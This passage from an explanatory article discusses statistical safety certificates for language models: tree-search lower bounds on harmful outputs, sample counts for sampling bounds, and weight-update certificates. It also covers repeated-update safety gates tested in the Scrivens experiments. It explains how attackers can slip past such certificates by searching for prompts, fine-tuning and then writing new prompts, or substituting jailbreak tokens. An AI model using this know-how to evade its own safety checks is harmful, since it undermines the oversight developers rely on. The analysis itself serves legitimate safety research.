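The total cannot exceed p, however badly the search chooses its branches, because it includes only harmful answers that the model could give. As long as the judge is right, this lower limit is certain to hold, whereas a limit from sampling can be wrong by chance.

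In one test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. At a temperature of 0.4 (low enough that the model seldom picks unlikely tokens), ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 10% for p. The tree search found harmful answers with a total probability of 0.00000134. So p could be anywhere between about one in 750,000 and one in ten.

The new bound can therefore show that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but not that it is safe. A useful upper bound from the tree would have to account for nearly all the probability in the unexplored branches. With 128,000 possible tokens, there are more than 10⁶⁵⁰ possible answers of up to 128 tokens.

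The upper limits from sampling ranged from 3.8% to 28.4% across the experiments. They were this high because Nazeri and colleagues gave each method only 1,000 tokens, enough for 11 to 95 answers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million safe answers to a single prompt. Each experiment covered several sampling settings and took about an hour on one H100 GPU. Its result applies only to the weights tested.

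Most of the experiments judged answers using a list of keywords. For a request about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, any answer that named one of three software tools counted as harmful, even if it was a general description of network software. Nazeri and colleagues leave bounds over whole distributions of prompts to future work.

A developer could combine single-prompt limits to cover a whole list, but this would require many safe answers. To show with 95% confidence that every one of 520 prompts has a failure probability below 1%, the developer would need 921 safe answers to each prompt, or about 480,000 in total.

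### Prompts chosen after the update

These sampling limits don't cover an attacker who searches for a prompt that works. If the true failure rate is 0.57%, which 520 safe answers can't rule out, an attacker who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one failure. A search guided by signals from the model should need far fewer attempts.

Certificates for weight updates also apply only to prompts chosen before the update. For those prompts, they cover every update within the certified radius, but an attacker can fine-tune the model and then write a new prompt for the resulting weights. Adding known jailbreaks to the prompt set extends the certificate to those jailbreaks only.

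A certificate for weights might also cover changes to the prompt. Chen and colleagues have a theorem that links weight noise to changed input tokens, but they call the link heuristic. A link of this kind is exact in a simple case. A language model turns each token into a vector by looking up a row in its embedding table. Replacing one token in a prompt with another has the same effect as overwriting the old token's row with the new token's row, if the old token appears only once in the prompt and the model uses the table for nothing else.

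This doesn't give a useful guarantee because the distances are too large. If an embedding row has 4,096 entries of typical size 0.02, overwriting it with an unrelated row is an update of length 1.8, nearly 500 times the certified radius of 0.0038. The basin is much wider along random directions, but that doesn't help because an attacker chooses which token to substitute. Many jailbreaks also add tokens, and changing the embedding table can't make a prompt longer.

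### Repeated updates

Repeated updates can take a model outside the certified radius. By the triangle inequality, the model's distance from its original weights is at most the sum of the lengths of the updates. If the radius is 0.0038, the model is certain to stay within it after three updates of length 0.001, but might not after a fourth.

Anyone who has kept the original weights can measure the distance directly, and it may be much less than the sum. If the updates are at right angles to one another, 14 of them fit. Repeated updates don't use up the regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, because only the final weights matter. But if the developer also wants to protect a newly learned task, the weights must stay within the regions for both tasks, which leaves less room for later learning.

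A model that stays close to the original also keeps its faults. Latif and colleagues note that a bound based on distance from the original limits improvement as much as deterioration.

To go beyond the original radius, the developer must certify the new weights from scratch, using new measurements. Applying the smoothing formula again to the old guarantee only gives the same bound as one long update. The chances of error add up across certificates. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 42 is wrong can be as high as 42%. Keeping the total at 1% requires about 1.8 times as many flawless samples for each certificate.

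Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that is updated indefinitely. To keep the total risk finite, the check on each update has to become steadily less likely to accept an unsafe one. Scrivens proves that if the check can't fully distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones, and its error rate falls fast enough (for instance, as 1/n² at the nth update), it will also accept only a finite number of safe updates on average. However, the theorem assumes that the check's evidence doesn't keep improving, and a developer can improve it by using more prompts each time. For a test that allows no failures and is meant to catch models that fail at least 1% of the time, 69 extra prompts halve the chance of a wrong acceptance. The prompts must be new, because training can adapt to a list that the developer reuses.

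Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tried repeated certification on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during 200 steps of LoRA training. The procedure accepted any step that stayed within a radius of 0.011 around the last model to pass a safety test. When a step went further, the procedure tested the new model and, if it passed, measured later steps from there. The weights moved 2.58 in total, 234 times the radius, with 42 tests and no rejections.

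The radius came from an estimated Lipschitz constant, so Scrivens calls the guarantee conditional. The tests were also weak. Each used only ten prompts, so a model that fails on 5% of prompts would pass 60% of the time. When Scrivens repeated the training with 50 prompts per test, 20 of 49 tests rejected the model, and the final model scored 0.98, which didn't meet the experiment's standard for safety.
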